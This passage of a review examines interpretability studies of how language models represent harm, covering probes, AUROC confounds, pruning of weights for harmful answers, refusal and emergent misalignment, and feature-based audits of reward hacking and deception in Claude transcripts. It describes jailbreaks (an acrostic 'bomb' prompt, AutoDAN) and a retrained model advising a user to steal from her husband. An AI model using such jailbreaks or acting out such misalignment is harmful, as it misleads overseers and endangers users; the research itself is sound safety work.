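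Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. So the clearest similarity between a model's activations for malware and hate speech may be that both lead to refusal.

Even refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models. These included refusals of requests involving hate speech or crime, questions with missing information, and requests beyond the model's abilities. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet steering along any of these directions had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. Sparse autoencoders showed a core of features shared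 by many kinds of refusal and others specific to particular kinds.

Refusals that have nothing to do with harm are a valuable control, but few studies of harm include them. A feature from the common core could be active on hate speech, on crime and on a question that is too vague to answer, and someone who tested it only on the first two might well label it "harm". Joad and colleagues took their harmless prompts mostly from WildGuardMix, a safety data set, and used XSTest's alarming-looking safe prompts for only one kind of refusal. They also measured activity just before the answer begins, where Zhao and colleagues had found that models represent refusal rather than harmfulness, so Joad and colleagues' results don't show how models represent harm earlier in the prompt.

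### AUROC and transfer between harms

Most studies of harm directions report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots a detector's sensitivity against its false-alarm rate as the alarm threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses. Suppose three harmful prompts score 9, 6 and 4, and three harmless ones score 5, 3 and 1. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

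AUROC does not depend on the threshold or on how common harmful prompts are, which makes it convenient for comparing models. Like specificity, though, it depends on which harmless prompts are used, so the same direction can have an AUROC of 1 when those prompts are recipes and 0.5 when they are from crime novels.

Researchers often add a transfer test, in which they find a direction using one kind of harm and test it on another. The test could succeed even if the two kinds don't share a representation. For example, a hypothetical model might represent each prompt with four numbers. Three respond to malware, hatred and injury respectively, and the fourth responds to a quirk of style common to the harmful prompts in the data set. A direction found using malware could then work on hatred because it picks up the style.

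| Prompt | Malware | Hatred | Injury | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware request | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Hate speech | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Plan to injure | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Everyday request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless request, same style | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Subtracting the everyday request from the malware request gives the direction (3, 0, 0, 2). The plan to injure someone scores 2 × 2 = 4 along it and the everyday request scores 0, so the direction transfers perfectly. But this model has no general representation of harm. The harmless request in the same style also scores 4, so the AUROC against prompts like that one would be 0.5. If the fourth number did represent harm in general, all the results except those for the harmless request in the same style would be the same.

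A confound can also make transfer fail. Wang and colleagues trained probes to distinguish a set of forbidden questions from Alpaca's instructions. On new prompts from the same sources, the probe for Gemma 3 27B was 99.4% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 1.2% on the harmful prompts in AdvBench and 0% on those in HarmBench, a similar collection. AdvBench consists of instructions, like Alpaca, so the probe may have learned to tell questions from instructions. They also trained a simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases, without access to the model. Its accuracy on the sources it was trained on ranged from 84% to 100%, and was mostly above 95%.

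### Fifty-five kinds of harm

*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim that harms share one direction. They trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B for each of 55 kinds of harm, including racial hatred, employment scams and weapons. Each probe was trained on ten harmful prompts and ten prompts from Alpaca, and its weights gave the direction for that kind of harm.

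Shah and colleagues used singular value decomposition to find out how many dimensions these directions need. The method finds the line along which a set of vectors extends furthest, then the perpendicular line that captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. The squared length captured by each line is its "energy", and the effective rank is the number of lines needed to reach a chosen share of the total. In every layer but one, a single line accounted for at least 95% of the energy.

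That sounds like a unified harm concept, but all 55 probes had Alpaca as their harmless side, so anything that sets the harmful data set apart from Alpaca would enter all 55 directions. Suppose each direction consists of a common part with length 5 and a part of its own with length 1, all perpendicular to one another. The main line then accounts for

(55 × 25 + 1) / (55 × 26) = 96%

of the energy, whether the common part is harm, an alarming tone or a habit of phrasing.

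Other results in the same paper suggest that what the probes have in common is not purely harm. When Shah and colleagues combined the probes and tested them on HarmBench and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy averaged 65%, against about 90% on data like that used in training. The words that most strongly activated the weapons probe in one layer included "terrorism" and "security", but also "the", "Halifax" and "Fairfield". Shah and colleagues included no harmless prompts on alarming subjects in training or in these tests, so nothing in the training required the probes to distinguish harm from alarming subject matter.

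The information about harm also spans more than one direction. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained, the new probes were again highly accurate.

They then steered along the main line. On 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, the share of safe responses rose from 89% to as much as 100%, with a small loss of accuracy on a general knowledge test. Steering also cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak, from 94% to 50%. Deleting the line raised the share of safe responses only to 91%.

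These results are hard to interpret as evidence about recognising harm. If the model relied on this direction to notice harmful requests, deleting it should have made harmful answers more common. The steering formula subtracts the direction, which should also have made harm harder to notice, yet the answers became safer. One possible explanation is that the direction affects what the model writes rather than what it recognises. Another is that the steering ran the opposite way, since singular value decomposition doesn't determine the direction's sign. The knowledge test doesn't measure unnecessary refusals, so these results also can't show whether the steered model would refuse to write a murder scene for a novelist.

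### Harm directions in an untrained model

In a 2026 report on LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace tracked harm directions through the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model with saved copies from every stage of training. They used 39 of these copies. For each of seven kinds of harm, they took 1,000 training prompts from the BeaverTails data set. The harmless prompts again came from Alpaca. The direction for each kind of harm was the average activation on its harmful prompts minus the average on the harmless ones.

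The AUROC was about 0.9 or higher for all seven kinds of harm, even in the copy of the model from before training began. That copy has random weights, so it cannot have a concept of harm. But it still gives each token its own pattern of activity, and two sets of prompts with different vocabularies therefore produce different averages, which is enough to tell BeaverTails from Alpaca. Because a model can produce a high AUROC on familiar data without having learned anything about harm, a study that reports a high AUROC without further controls is weaker evidence.

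Maruyama and Pace next had a language model reword the test prompts with different vocabulary. At early checkpoints, AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm, but for violence and privacy violations it stayed near its maximum even before training, so some other cue must have survived the rewording. They then used harmless prompts from Wang and colleagues that match harmful ones in sentence structure. The untrained model was close to chance on these (an earlier draft by Maruyama and Pace gives a range of roughly 0.5 to 0.7), and AUROC rose during training. When the harmless prompts also differed in phrasing, early AUROC was high again.

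The rise on the structure-matched prompts is the report's best evidence that training creates something beyond sensitivity to vocabulary and format. But replacing "bomb" with "bread" makes a prompt both harmless and unalarming, so the model may have learned only that some subjects are more alarming than others. Harmless prompts about bombs would be needed to distinguish sensitivity to harm from sensitivity to alarming subjects.

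The seven directions remained distinct, but those for violence, financial crime, drugs and other non-violent crime were fairly similar. The direction for privacy violations was the least similar to these four, and those for discrimination and hate speech fell in between. Maruyama and Pace interpret this as a general component of harm alongside parts specific to each kind. However, some of the same grouping was already present in the untrained model, where it can only reflect the data. Most of the reorganisation happened in the first 100,000 training steps.

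This result differs less than it seems to from Shah and colleagues' single line, because directions can share a large common part and still differ systematically. Maruyama and Pace used a hundred times as many prompts for each kind of harm, so the differences they found between kinds are probably more reliable.

Steering gave a clearer result than AUROC did. They added directions from six stages of training to the finished chat model, which normally refused 31% of a mixture of harmful and harmless questions. Directions from the earliest stages mostly produced incoherent text. Adding directions from later stages made the model refuse more often, sometimes nearly every question, but subtracting them lowered refusals only modestly. The early directions could be expected to fail because later training had reorganised the model's activity, but their failure shows that a direction can separate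 two data sets almost perfectly and still be useless for controlling the model.

### Better controls

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) noticed that AdvBench's harmful prompts all end with a full stop, while Alpaca's instructions usually don't. A detector of full stops could therefore separate the two collections almost as well as a detector of harm, so he removed the punctuation. He used 100 prompts from each collection to find directions for harmful intent in 12 small models, then tested them on prompts from both collections and three other sources, including XSTest's safe prompts. The average AUROC was 0.982.

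Some of the models had received no safety training, and others had had their refusal direction removed by other people. All had an AUROC of at least 0.970, and removing the refusal direction changed it by no more than 0.003. This counts against the trained-refusal explanation, because we would not expect a model that never learned to refuse anything to have a feature for things it has learned to refuse. An untrained network would have been another useful control, given what Maruyama and Pace found.

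The result also looks better than Wang and colleagues' finding that probes misclassify many of XSTest's safe prompts, but both can be right. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can score most safe prompts below most harmful ones and still score many safe prompts above its threshold for flagging harm.

Llorente-Saguer recommends reporting sensitivity at a false-alarm rate of 1% for this reason. His best directions had an average sensitivity of 79.7% at that rate. If 1% of prompts are harmful, as in the traffic example earlier, about 45% of their alarms would be correct. One deployed safety classifier had an AUROC of 0.94 but a sensitivity of only 30% at the same false-alarm rate, so about 23% of its alarms would be correct.

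He also compared two ways of summarising a prompt's activations in the same layer. One takes the highest value of each number across all the tokens, and the other uses only the last token. The resulting harm directions were 73 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of about 0.3), although each still detected harm well when he applied it to the other's data. A model's "harm direction" therefore depends partly on the method used to measure it, and the apparent similarity between the directions for malware and hate speech must too.

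Hard negatives are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained probes on English prompts in two chat models and tested them in other languages. The probes did worse in low-resource languages, but this showed only with hard negatives. Translating a request changes its words but not the harm it would do, so a unified concept of harm should still apply after translation, at least in languages the model understands well.

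*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) replaced the common Alpaca baseline with matched harmless prompts for 11 categories of harm. For each category, it subtracted the average activations on the matched prompts from the average on the harmful ones, then removed the part along a direction for general harm. If harm were entirely general, the remainder should contain only the topic. In some categories, it still contained harmfulness, consistently across three models. This supports a mixed representation better than comparisons with Alpaca can, because matching removes many accidental differences between data sets, but prompts matched by topic may still differ in how alarming they are.

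### Harm signals across layers

Harm directions can develop differently across a model's few dozen layers. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) fitted a separate harm direction at every layer of four models with seven or eight billion parameters, then measured how strongly each prompt's last token aligned with these directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, this alignment started near zero for harmful prompts in roughly the first eight layers and rose steadily after that, while for harmless prompts it stayed flat or fluctuated. The signal appeared at about layer 7 for jailbreaks and about layer 19 for social stereotypes.

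Mohammad and Bayazıt interpret the rise as the model gradually detecting harmful intent. They may be right, but they used a different direction at each layer, chosen because it separated harmful from harmless prompts there. The rise shows that the two kinds of prompt become easier to separate, which could happen without any single representation of harm growing stronger. The difference in timing is hard to explain if one process handles all harms. However, jailbreaks are a style of prompt rather than a kind of harm, and their early signal may come from their unusual format.

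Their tests included XSTest, where the method scored between 90.8 and 95.8 on F1, a measure out of 100 that balances missed harms against false alarms. A simple classifier that used only the model's input embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens before any layer has processed them, scored between 87.9 and 91.8. Most of the performance on XSTest was therefore available from the words alone, so the method's high scores are not strong evidence that it can distinguish harm from alarming vocabulary. The later layers helped more with disguised requests, raising Llama's F1 score on a set of jailbreaks from 79.4 to 95.8.

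### Safety methods that work across harms

If different harms share a representation, a safety method built for one should also help with others. *When Do Model Internals Help* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) tested this with cybercrime, physical harm and toxicity in three chat models. It compared three kinds of steering with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which changes a model's weights by training it on pairs of better and worse answers.

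DPO transferred best, and training on a single kind of harm often improved general safety. The two simpler steering methods transferred little and sometimes made general safety worse. Their poor transfer is weak evidence that harms have separate directions, because these methods barely worked even on the kind of harm they targeted. On one well-known jailbreak, the unmodified models gave harmful answers 41.1% of the time, compared with 40.7% after the simplest kind of steering and 2.7% after DPO.

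DPO's success is also ambiguous, because DPO can make a model more likely to refuse in general. Guan and colleagues checked for this with XSTest and found that training on general safety data raised unnecessary refusals from 20.5% to 27.7%. Some of the transfer between harms could come from this general caution. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports another kind of transfer, in which pruning weights identified from one harm also reduced harmful answers about others.

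### A general feature built from specific ones

Most studies so far start with labelled prompts and look for a direction that separates them by label. That direction may be only a sum of separate features for malware, hatred and injury that the model itself never combines.

Lindsey and colleagues avoided this problem by tracing the connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that features for particular dangers feed into general harmful-request features. The specific features were active in both ordinary text and chats, while the general ones were active mainly in chats. Across 200 harmful prompts, several dozen features consistently influenced refusals, and these fell loosely into several groups by meaning.

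Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns about many separate harms from its original training text, and that later training as an assistant combines them into a general feature that triggers refusal. Maruyama and Pace found compatible evidence in Olmo, where privacy and hate speech moved closer to the general harm direction when fine-tuning on example answers began.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their tool found very few refusal features when they trained it only on ordinary text. This supports the account less than it seems to, because a tool that has never processed a conversation would probably miss features that are active mainly in conversations, regardless of when the model learned them. The connections they report also come from an imperfect stand-in for the model, and they say the method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

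One jailbreak prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initial letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and asked how to make one. Claude spelled out the word and began to give instructions before stopping itself. When it had written only "BOMB", the two most plausible harm or refusal features were at about 30% and 10% of their activity for a direct request. Artificially activating a feature for making a bomb at that point switched on the harmful-request features. An alarming word was evidently not enough to activate the general features fully, and they seem to respond to a request to do something dangerous with the thing it names.

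That counts against a simple detector of charged words, but the features could still reflect trained refusal, since they contribute to refusal, are active mostly in conversations, and cover requests that are merely inappropriate. Lindsey and colleagues' ordinary advertisements for bleach or ammonia are good harmless controls for chemical danger, but they are not alarming. A test for salience would need something alarming but harmless, such as a novelist's request for a bombing scene. To test for trained refusal, researchers would need a seriously harmful request of a kind that Claude was never trained to decline.

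## Does disabling shared weights show that harm is unified?

A feature can show that a model carries information about harm, but not which parts the model needs to produce harmful text. Pruning can find those parts by removing weights and seeing what the model then does worse, much as neuropsychologists learn what a brain region does from people who have lost it. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) used pruning to look for the weights behind harmful answers in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*. When they removed weights that a model used to write malware, the model also became much worse at producing hate speech and instructions for injuring people.

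This is the best evidence so far that different harms have something in common inside a model, but Orgad and colleagues have become more cautious about how much. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism*. The latest is titled *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism, Shared Across Harm Types*. "Shared" is a weaker word than "unified", because harms can share a mechanism and still differ in other ways. The change from "content" to "responses" also limits the claim to how models answer requests.

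### Choosing the weights

The method starts with a harmful prompt and a harmful response to it. The loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the response, so a low loss means that the model produces the response readily. The gradient ∂L/∂W measures how fast the loss changes as a weight W increases. Multiplying the two gives the weight's importance score:

I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W

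Setting a weight W to zero changes it by −W, so the loss should change by about −W × ∂L/∂W, which is the score with its sign reversed. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1. Removing it should raise the loss by about 0.1, making the harmful response roughly 10% less likely. If the gradient were +0.2 instead, the score would be +0.1 and removing the weight would make the response more likely. Orgad and colleagues average the scores over several hundred responses and consider only the weights with the most negative averages.

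Older versions of this method ignore the sign because engineers use them to shrink networks and want to keep every influential weight. Here the sign separates weights that help produce a harmful response from those that hinder it.

Many of the weights that help to write malware also help to write anything else. Orgad and colleagues therefore compute a second set of scores on everyday instructions from Alpaca, this time ignoring the sign, and spare the weights that matter most for those:

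pruned weights = top q% for harmful responses − top p% for everyday tasks

The researchers tried many values of p and q and looked for ones that nearly eliminated harmful answers while keeping general ability high. The separation from everyday abilities is therefore partly built into the method. They found that disabling the weights left over after the subtraction is enough to stop most harmful answers.

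These weights make up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, or 40,000 to 80,000 parameters in a model with eight billion.

The main experiments used the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B. These models already refuse most harmful requests, so Orgad and colleagues bypassed refusal when testing them. An automatic classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how useful it would be to the person asking, so a long but useless answer would score low.

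Llama's average score on harmful requests fell from 0.55 to 0.04, while its accuracy on a general knowledge quiz fell only from 68% to 64%. The smaller Qwen model's score fell from 0.17 to 0.00, and its quiz accuracy from 69% to 65%. The pruned models often repeated a single letter or looped through half-formed sentences. In a talk to the Bau lab, an interpretability research group, Orgad (2026) said that the models became incoherent only when the request was harmful.

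### Transfer between harms

To test whether different harms depend on the same weights, Orgad and colleagues pruned weights they had selected using one category of harm, then tested the model on another. Some prompts fit two categories. For instance, a request for malware that steals personal data is also a request to violate someone's privacy. Such overlap would make transfer between the categories trivial, so the researchers removed these prompts with the help of a language model and checked the rest by hand.

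Pruning the weights for any one category substantially reduced harmful answers in every other category tested, in all three models. In Llama, the weights for malware also mattered for adult content, hate speech and physical harm. Pruning also reduced harmful answers in every language tested, so the weights do not depend only on English wording.

The sets of weights also overlapped. Orgad and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of 100 weights with 40 in common contain 160 different weights, so their index is 40/160, or 0.25. The index was consistently higher for two harm categories than for a harm category and trivia questions, where it was close to zero.

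This is stronger evidence than a probe that transfers between harms, because removing the weights changes what the model does. It is also harder to attribute to a quirk of one data set, since the test prompts came from a different collection. But the comparison was with trivia questions, which need much shorter answers than a request for hacking instructions. A closer comparison would have been long answers that are alarming but harmless, such as a nurse's guide to treating overdoses.

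### The controls

Orgad and colleagues also removed the same number of weights at random, matched for size and position in the model. This had almost no effect on harmful answers or on general ability, which rules out the possibility that removing any similar set of weights would reduce harmful answers. That was never very likely, because removing any one weight from a large model usually has little effect.

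A harder test kept the top-ranked weights and removed the next ones in the ranking. This also reduced harmful answers, but less than removing the top-ranked weights did. The difference was modest in Llama and large in the Qwen models, and it grew when refusal was bypassed more strongly. At least in Llama, the chosen weights look more like the top of a gradual ranking than a self-contained part of the model with a clear boundary.

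The most informative control applied the same method to factual knowledge. The models lost the ability to answer trivia questions and the ability to give harmful answers at about the same rate. Evidently, the method can't remove every ability without damaging others. But factual knowledge is an unusually difficult case, because instructions for making a weapon depend on it as much as quiz answers do. A narrow skill such as writing limericks would make a fairer comparison. Orgad and colleagues accept that other abilities may be separable in the same way as harmful answers.

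The weights are few but spread across many layers. Refusal depended on a band of five to seven consecutive layers, between 11% and 16% of each model. Orgad and colleagues searched for a similar band for harmful answers but did not find one. Llama needed half of its layers to reproduce the full effect, and in the Qwen models no half was enough. In the talk, Orgad had described the weights as a bottleneck that information passes through when the model generates an answer, but these later results make a single bottleneck unlikely.

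### Producing, recognising, explaining and refusing

A model can deal with harm in several ways. It can produce harmful text, say whether a request is harmful, explain why, or refuse. Orgad and colleagues measured all four before and after pruning the weights for harmful answers:

| | Llama 8B before | Llama 8B after | Qwen 14B before | Qwen 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0–1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
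| Harmful requests it calls harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests it calls harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests it refuses | 85% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The pruned models could no longer write useful malware but could still explain why malware is dangerous. The shared weights therefore cannot be a complete concept of harm, since the models still recognised and explained harm without them.

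Orgad and colleagues describe recognition as largely intact after pruning, but this overstates the result for Llama. Their overall measure, which averages accuracy on harmful and harmless requests, falls from 98.5% to 84% for Llama. The drop could matter more in practice if harmful requests are rare. If 1% of requests were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, 33% of the requests that the original model called harmful would really be harmful, compared with 3% for the pruned model. Real requests would probably be easier to classify than those in the test, where the harmless requests were counterparts of harmful ones.

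The surviving abilities were also hard to observe without bypassing refusal. When asked only whether a request was harmful, the pruned Qwen model refused 91% of the time. When asked to explain the harm, it refused 99% of the time, compared with 1% before pruning.

Orgad and colleagues also pruned the weights behind refusal. Both models then refused far less and gave more harmful answers. Because removing one set of weights leaves refusal intact and removing the other leaves the ability to give harmful answers intact, they call this a double dissociation, the pattern neuropsychologists look for to show that two abilities are separate. For example, if one patient can understand speech but not produce it, and another can produce speech but not understand it, this suggests that the two abilities rely on different parts of the brain.

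The comparison with such patients is imperfect. A person can both understand and speak, but a model can't both refuse a request and answer it. A single control that ran from complying to refusing could therefore produce the whole pattern. Turning it towards refusal would reduce harmful answers and spare refusal, and turning it towards compliance would reduce refusal and spare harmful answers. The incoherent output is the best argument against this explanation, because a model pushed towards refusal should still refuse coherently.

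The sets of weights for the four abilities overlap very little, with Jaccard indices below 0.033, but another of the paper's results weakens this as evidence for separate mechanisms. Orgad and colleagues used two methods to find refusal weights, and both removed most refusals. In Llama, the two sets shared only about 0.02% of their weights. If two nearly disjoint sets can both control refusal, then disjoint sets don't prove that refusal and harmful answers rely on separate mechanisms. Also, one of the refusal methods could select only weights that the method for harmful answers excludes, so those two sets could not have overlapped in any model.

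Refusal was not cleanly separate from recognition either. After one kind of refusal pruning, Qwen called only 18% of harmful requests harmful. Its explanations of why requests were harmful were still fluent, but some were nonsense. For example, it objected to a request about pirating software on the grounds that the phrase was ambiguous and might refer to games about pirates. These results complicate Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal are separate in model activations.

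In Llama, Orgad and colleagues showed only half of the dissociation between producing harm and recognising it, because they could not prune the model's ability to recognise harm without also destroying its general knowledge and coherence. They could do so in Qwen, which then called none of the harmful requests harmful but still refused 81% of them when given them directly. Qwen therefore seems to refuse without recognising harm, although the pruning may instead have removed some of its ability to answer "yes". Its average score on a set of reasoning tests, some of which consist of yes-or-no questions, also fell from 0.66 to 0.51.

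At Orgad's talk, one listener asked whether such differences between Llama and Qwen reflected the models or an unreliable method, and suggested repeating the analysis on several sizes of each model. The differences would be much more believable if all the models within each family resembled one another. Orgad agreed, and said the team had wanted to include the larger Qwen model but had found the experiments too heavy.

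### Harm or what the model refuses

Several of the paper's results suggest that the shared weights have a history of refusal training in common, rather than harm. The clearest result comes from harmless questions about money. Llama refused 2.3% of them before pruning and 70.1% afterwards, and the share it answered at length fell from 86.4% to 12.1%. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but the smaller one began with an apology in 73% of cases and the larger one in 46%. Neither had apologised at all before pruning.

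If the weights served only to produce harm, removing them should not have affected harmless questions. Safety training teaches models to refuse some finance requests, such as help with insider trading, and Orgad and colleagues conclude that the weights are closely tied to what a model has learned to refuse. Llama's new tendency to call harmless requests harmful fits the same explanation, because both changes make the model more likely to treat requests that resemble forbidden ones as forbidden.

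Across the models and training stages that Orgad and colleagues compared, pruning also tended to reduce harmful answers most where it increased refusals most. The correlation was 0.656, so differences in refusal account for about 43% of the variation in harm reduction. Each model could contribute several points, one for each limit on lost accuracy, so the correlation rests on less independent evidence than the number of points suggests. The study also identified refusals by keywords, so it counted a warning that something was illegal as a refusal even if the model then answered.

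Orgad and colleagues reply that refusal cannot be the whole explanation, because harmful output falls even when they disable refusal. When they allowed quiz accuracy to drop by up to 0.10, pruning still reduced harmfulness by 97.0% in Llama and by more than 90% in both Qwen models. The reduction was only 39.7% in a version of Mistral 7B with no explicit safety training.

Orgad and colleagues then followed the effect through the training of Olmo 3 7B. Pruning with refusal disabled reduced harmfulness by 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and by 94.1% after preference training with DPO. They propose that safety training first teaches the model to refuse and then, with further training, concentrates what the model needs for harmful answers into a small set of weights. They add that a more controlled experiment would have to establish whether DPO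 itself causes this concentration.

This is a serious reply, and it probably does show that the weights do more than trigger refusals. The size of the effect in Olmo, though, depends heavily on how much lost accuracy one tolerates:

| Allowed loss in quiz accuracy | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the original (about 0.044) | 29.2% | 36.6% | 29.3% |
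| 0.05 | 38.5% | 83.1% | 72.8% |
| 0.10 | 38.5% | 94.1% | 95.6% |

The top row comes from an earlier version of the paper, which set the limit as a share of each model's original accuracy. At that limit, the stages hardly differ. The large difference appears when the limit rises from about 0.044 to 0.05, so it may depend on only a few pruning settings. Olmo answered only about 44% of the quiz questions correctly before pruning, so a 0.10 drop in accuracy would mean losing nearly a quarter of its correct answers.

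Disabling refusal did not remove it completely, either. Orgad said in the talk that the team could not remove enough of it without ruining the model. The pruned Llama answered one request about identity theft with a fragment saying that the topic was not "safe, legal, and healthy", which reads like the remains of a refusal. But leftover refusals can explain only some of the reduction, because Qwen's strings of repeated letters do not read like refusals.

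Even if none of the reduction came from refusals, the weights might still be shared because of refusal training. Preference training could have grouped malware, hate speech and physical harm together simply because it discouraged answering in all three cases. Orgad seems to favor this explanation. When she discussed the financial questions in the talk, she said of the cause of the compression, "I think it's refusal."

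To separate the two possibilities, researchers could train a model to refuse questions about chess, gardening and opera, none of which is harmful, and then prune the weights it needs to answer questions about chess. If the model also lost the ability to discuss gardening and opera but kept its other abilities, refusal training alone would be enough to create shared weights. If it lost only chess, the sharing among harms would be much better evidence that the model treats harm as a category.

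It would also help to know whether different harms share weights before safety training. The comparison between training stages measures how cleanly harmful answers separate from general ability, not whether malware and hate speech depend on the same weights. Orgad and colleagues tested transfer between harms in three chat models that had all learned to refuse. Model size matters as well. Harmful answers were inseparable from general ability in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, separable with considerable loss of general ability in one with seven billion, and most separable in the two largest.

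### Emergent misalignment

If a model had one mechanism for producing harm, that mechanism should be active when the model behaves badly without being asked to. Researchers can test this with emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after a model is trained on a narrow set of bad examples. For instance, a model trained on incorrect medical advice may give sinister answers to innocent questions unrelated to medicine.

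Orgad and colleagues used three sets of bad examples, on medical advice, extreme sports and risky investments. For each set, they trained a copy of the model on 5,000 examples and had it answer 1,000 further prompts. They used those answers to score the weights, pruned the highest-scoring weights from the original model, and then trained the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples. Another language model judged the pruned model's answers to open-ended questions. An answer counted as emergent misalignment if it was coherent, clearly misaligned and outside the topic of the training data, so advice to gamble one's savings would not count after training on risky investments.

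Pruning reduced emergent misalignment substantially. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, an unpruned Qwen model trained on bad medical advice suggested she consider stealing from him for leverage, while the pruned one suggested couples therapy. In most cases, weights found with one set of examples worked about as well for another. Removing random weights did not help. The pruned models still learned to give bad advice on the narrow topic as readily as the others did, so pruning only limited how far the behaviour spread.

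These results involve different weights from the ones for harmful answers, so they support unity less than they at first seem to. When Orgad and colleagues removed the weights for harmful answers and then trained the model on the bad examples, emergent misalignment fell only occasionally, and by much less. They take this to support earlier suggestions that complying with harmful requests and emergent misalignment are distinct. Earlier versions of the paper had explained emergent misalignment by the compression of harmful capabilities.

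The models therefore have at least two sets of weights that are shared across topics. One matters when a user asks for something harmful, and the other when a model gives a harmful answer to an innocent question. This counts against the view that either set represents harm as such, because the answers are harmful in both cases. The refusal explanation fits better, since ordinary refusal training concerns requests, and someone who complains about a husband has not requested anything a model would refuse.

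A defender of a unified harm concept could answer that the concept lies earlier in the model, where the model recognises harm, and that the two sets of weights belong to separate routes for producing harmful output. Pruning the production weights can't rule this out, but if the concept does lie earlier, the pruning results aren't evidence for it either.

### Necessity without sufficiency

Orgad and colleagues state that their experiments show the pruned weights are necessary for harmful answers, not that they are sufficient. The weights are necessary if the model cannot give harmful answers without them. They would be sufficient in the strict sense if they could produce harmful answers by themselves, which is hardly possible for 40,000 weights out of eight billion. They would be sufficient in a weaker sense if strengthening them made an otherwise well-behaved model give harmful answers.

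Showing that the same weights are necessary for different harms is only weak evidence of what those weights represent. Closing the only bridge to an island stops both the post van and the ambulance without affecting traffic on the mainland, but the bridge does not represent anything about letters or medical emergencies. Similarly, malware and hate speech could depend on the same weights because both require a step that ordinary answers do not, such as continuing with a response that the model has learned to avoid.

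Strengthening the weights instead of removing them would test whether they are sufficient to produce harm. A listener at the talk suggested this, and Orgad said she had not tried it but would expect an effect. If strengthening weights identified using malware made a model produce racial abuse unprompted, the case for a shared mechanism would be considerably stronger. Researchers would still need to check that the model had not just become more compliant with requests in general.

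The weights are necessary only for the model in its current form. After Orgad and colleagues retrained the pruned models on a small number of harmful examples, part of the ability came back. The new answers often had the form of a harmful answer but little content. When asked to develop a tool for generating fake reviews, the original Llama model described the tool's features in detail, while the pruned and retrained one gave a name and a one-sentence description. The automatic classifier gave such pairs fairly similar scores, so Orgad and colleagues had another model judge how useful each answer would be to a malicious user. The pruned models produced many more answers of little use.

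The recovery suggests that pruning had blocked access to knowledge that remained in the models. An audience member asked whether repeating the search after retraining would find the same weights, and Orgad did not know. The answer matters for whether harm is unified. If retraining on malware alone also restored hate speech, and did so through a new set of weights, the link between the two harms would have to lie outside the weights that Orgad and colleagues removed.

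## What can be concluded when a labelled feature is active during misbehaviour?

AI developers also use features to investigate their own models' misbehaviour. They find the features that were active in the transcript and use their labels to describe what was happening inside the model. This is reverse inference again, because the labels come from other texts.

The most detailed example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the abilities and safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available only to selected partners. The report's cases come from early versions of the model, mostly working as a coding agent, which runs commands as well as writing text.

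Anthropic began with a list of concepts, including deception, distress and reward hacking (scoring well on a task in a way that defeats its purpose). An automated system built pairs of contrasting texts for each concept, which Anthropic used to find the matching features. Anthropic then sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a feature's highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a comparison set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts, and researchers read the most worrying ones.

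A flag is weak evidence by itself. Each feature will flag about 1% of transcripts like those in the comparison set, so at least one of 20 independent features would flag about 18% of them (1 − 0.99²⁰). A feature also has more chances to reach a high value in a long session. This is acceptable in a search tool as long as someone reads the transcripts it flags.

Before the final review, Anthropic removed groups in which a feature was active for "uninteresting reasons", such as Claude reading about manipulation or writing a story about it. The features therefore aren't specific to the model's own misconduct. The remaining cases fit their labels partly because Anthropic discarded cases that didn't, so they can't be used to estimate specificity.

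### The evidence beside the labels

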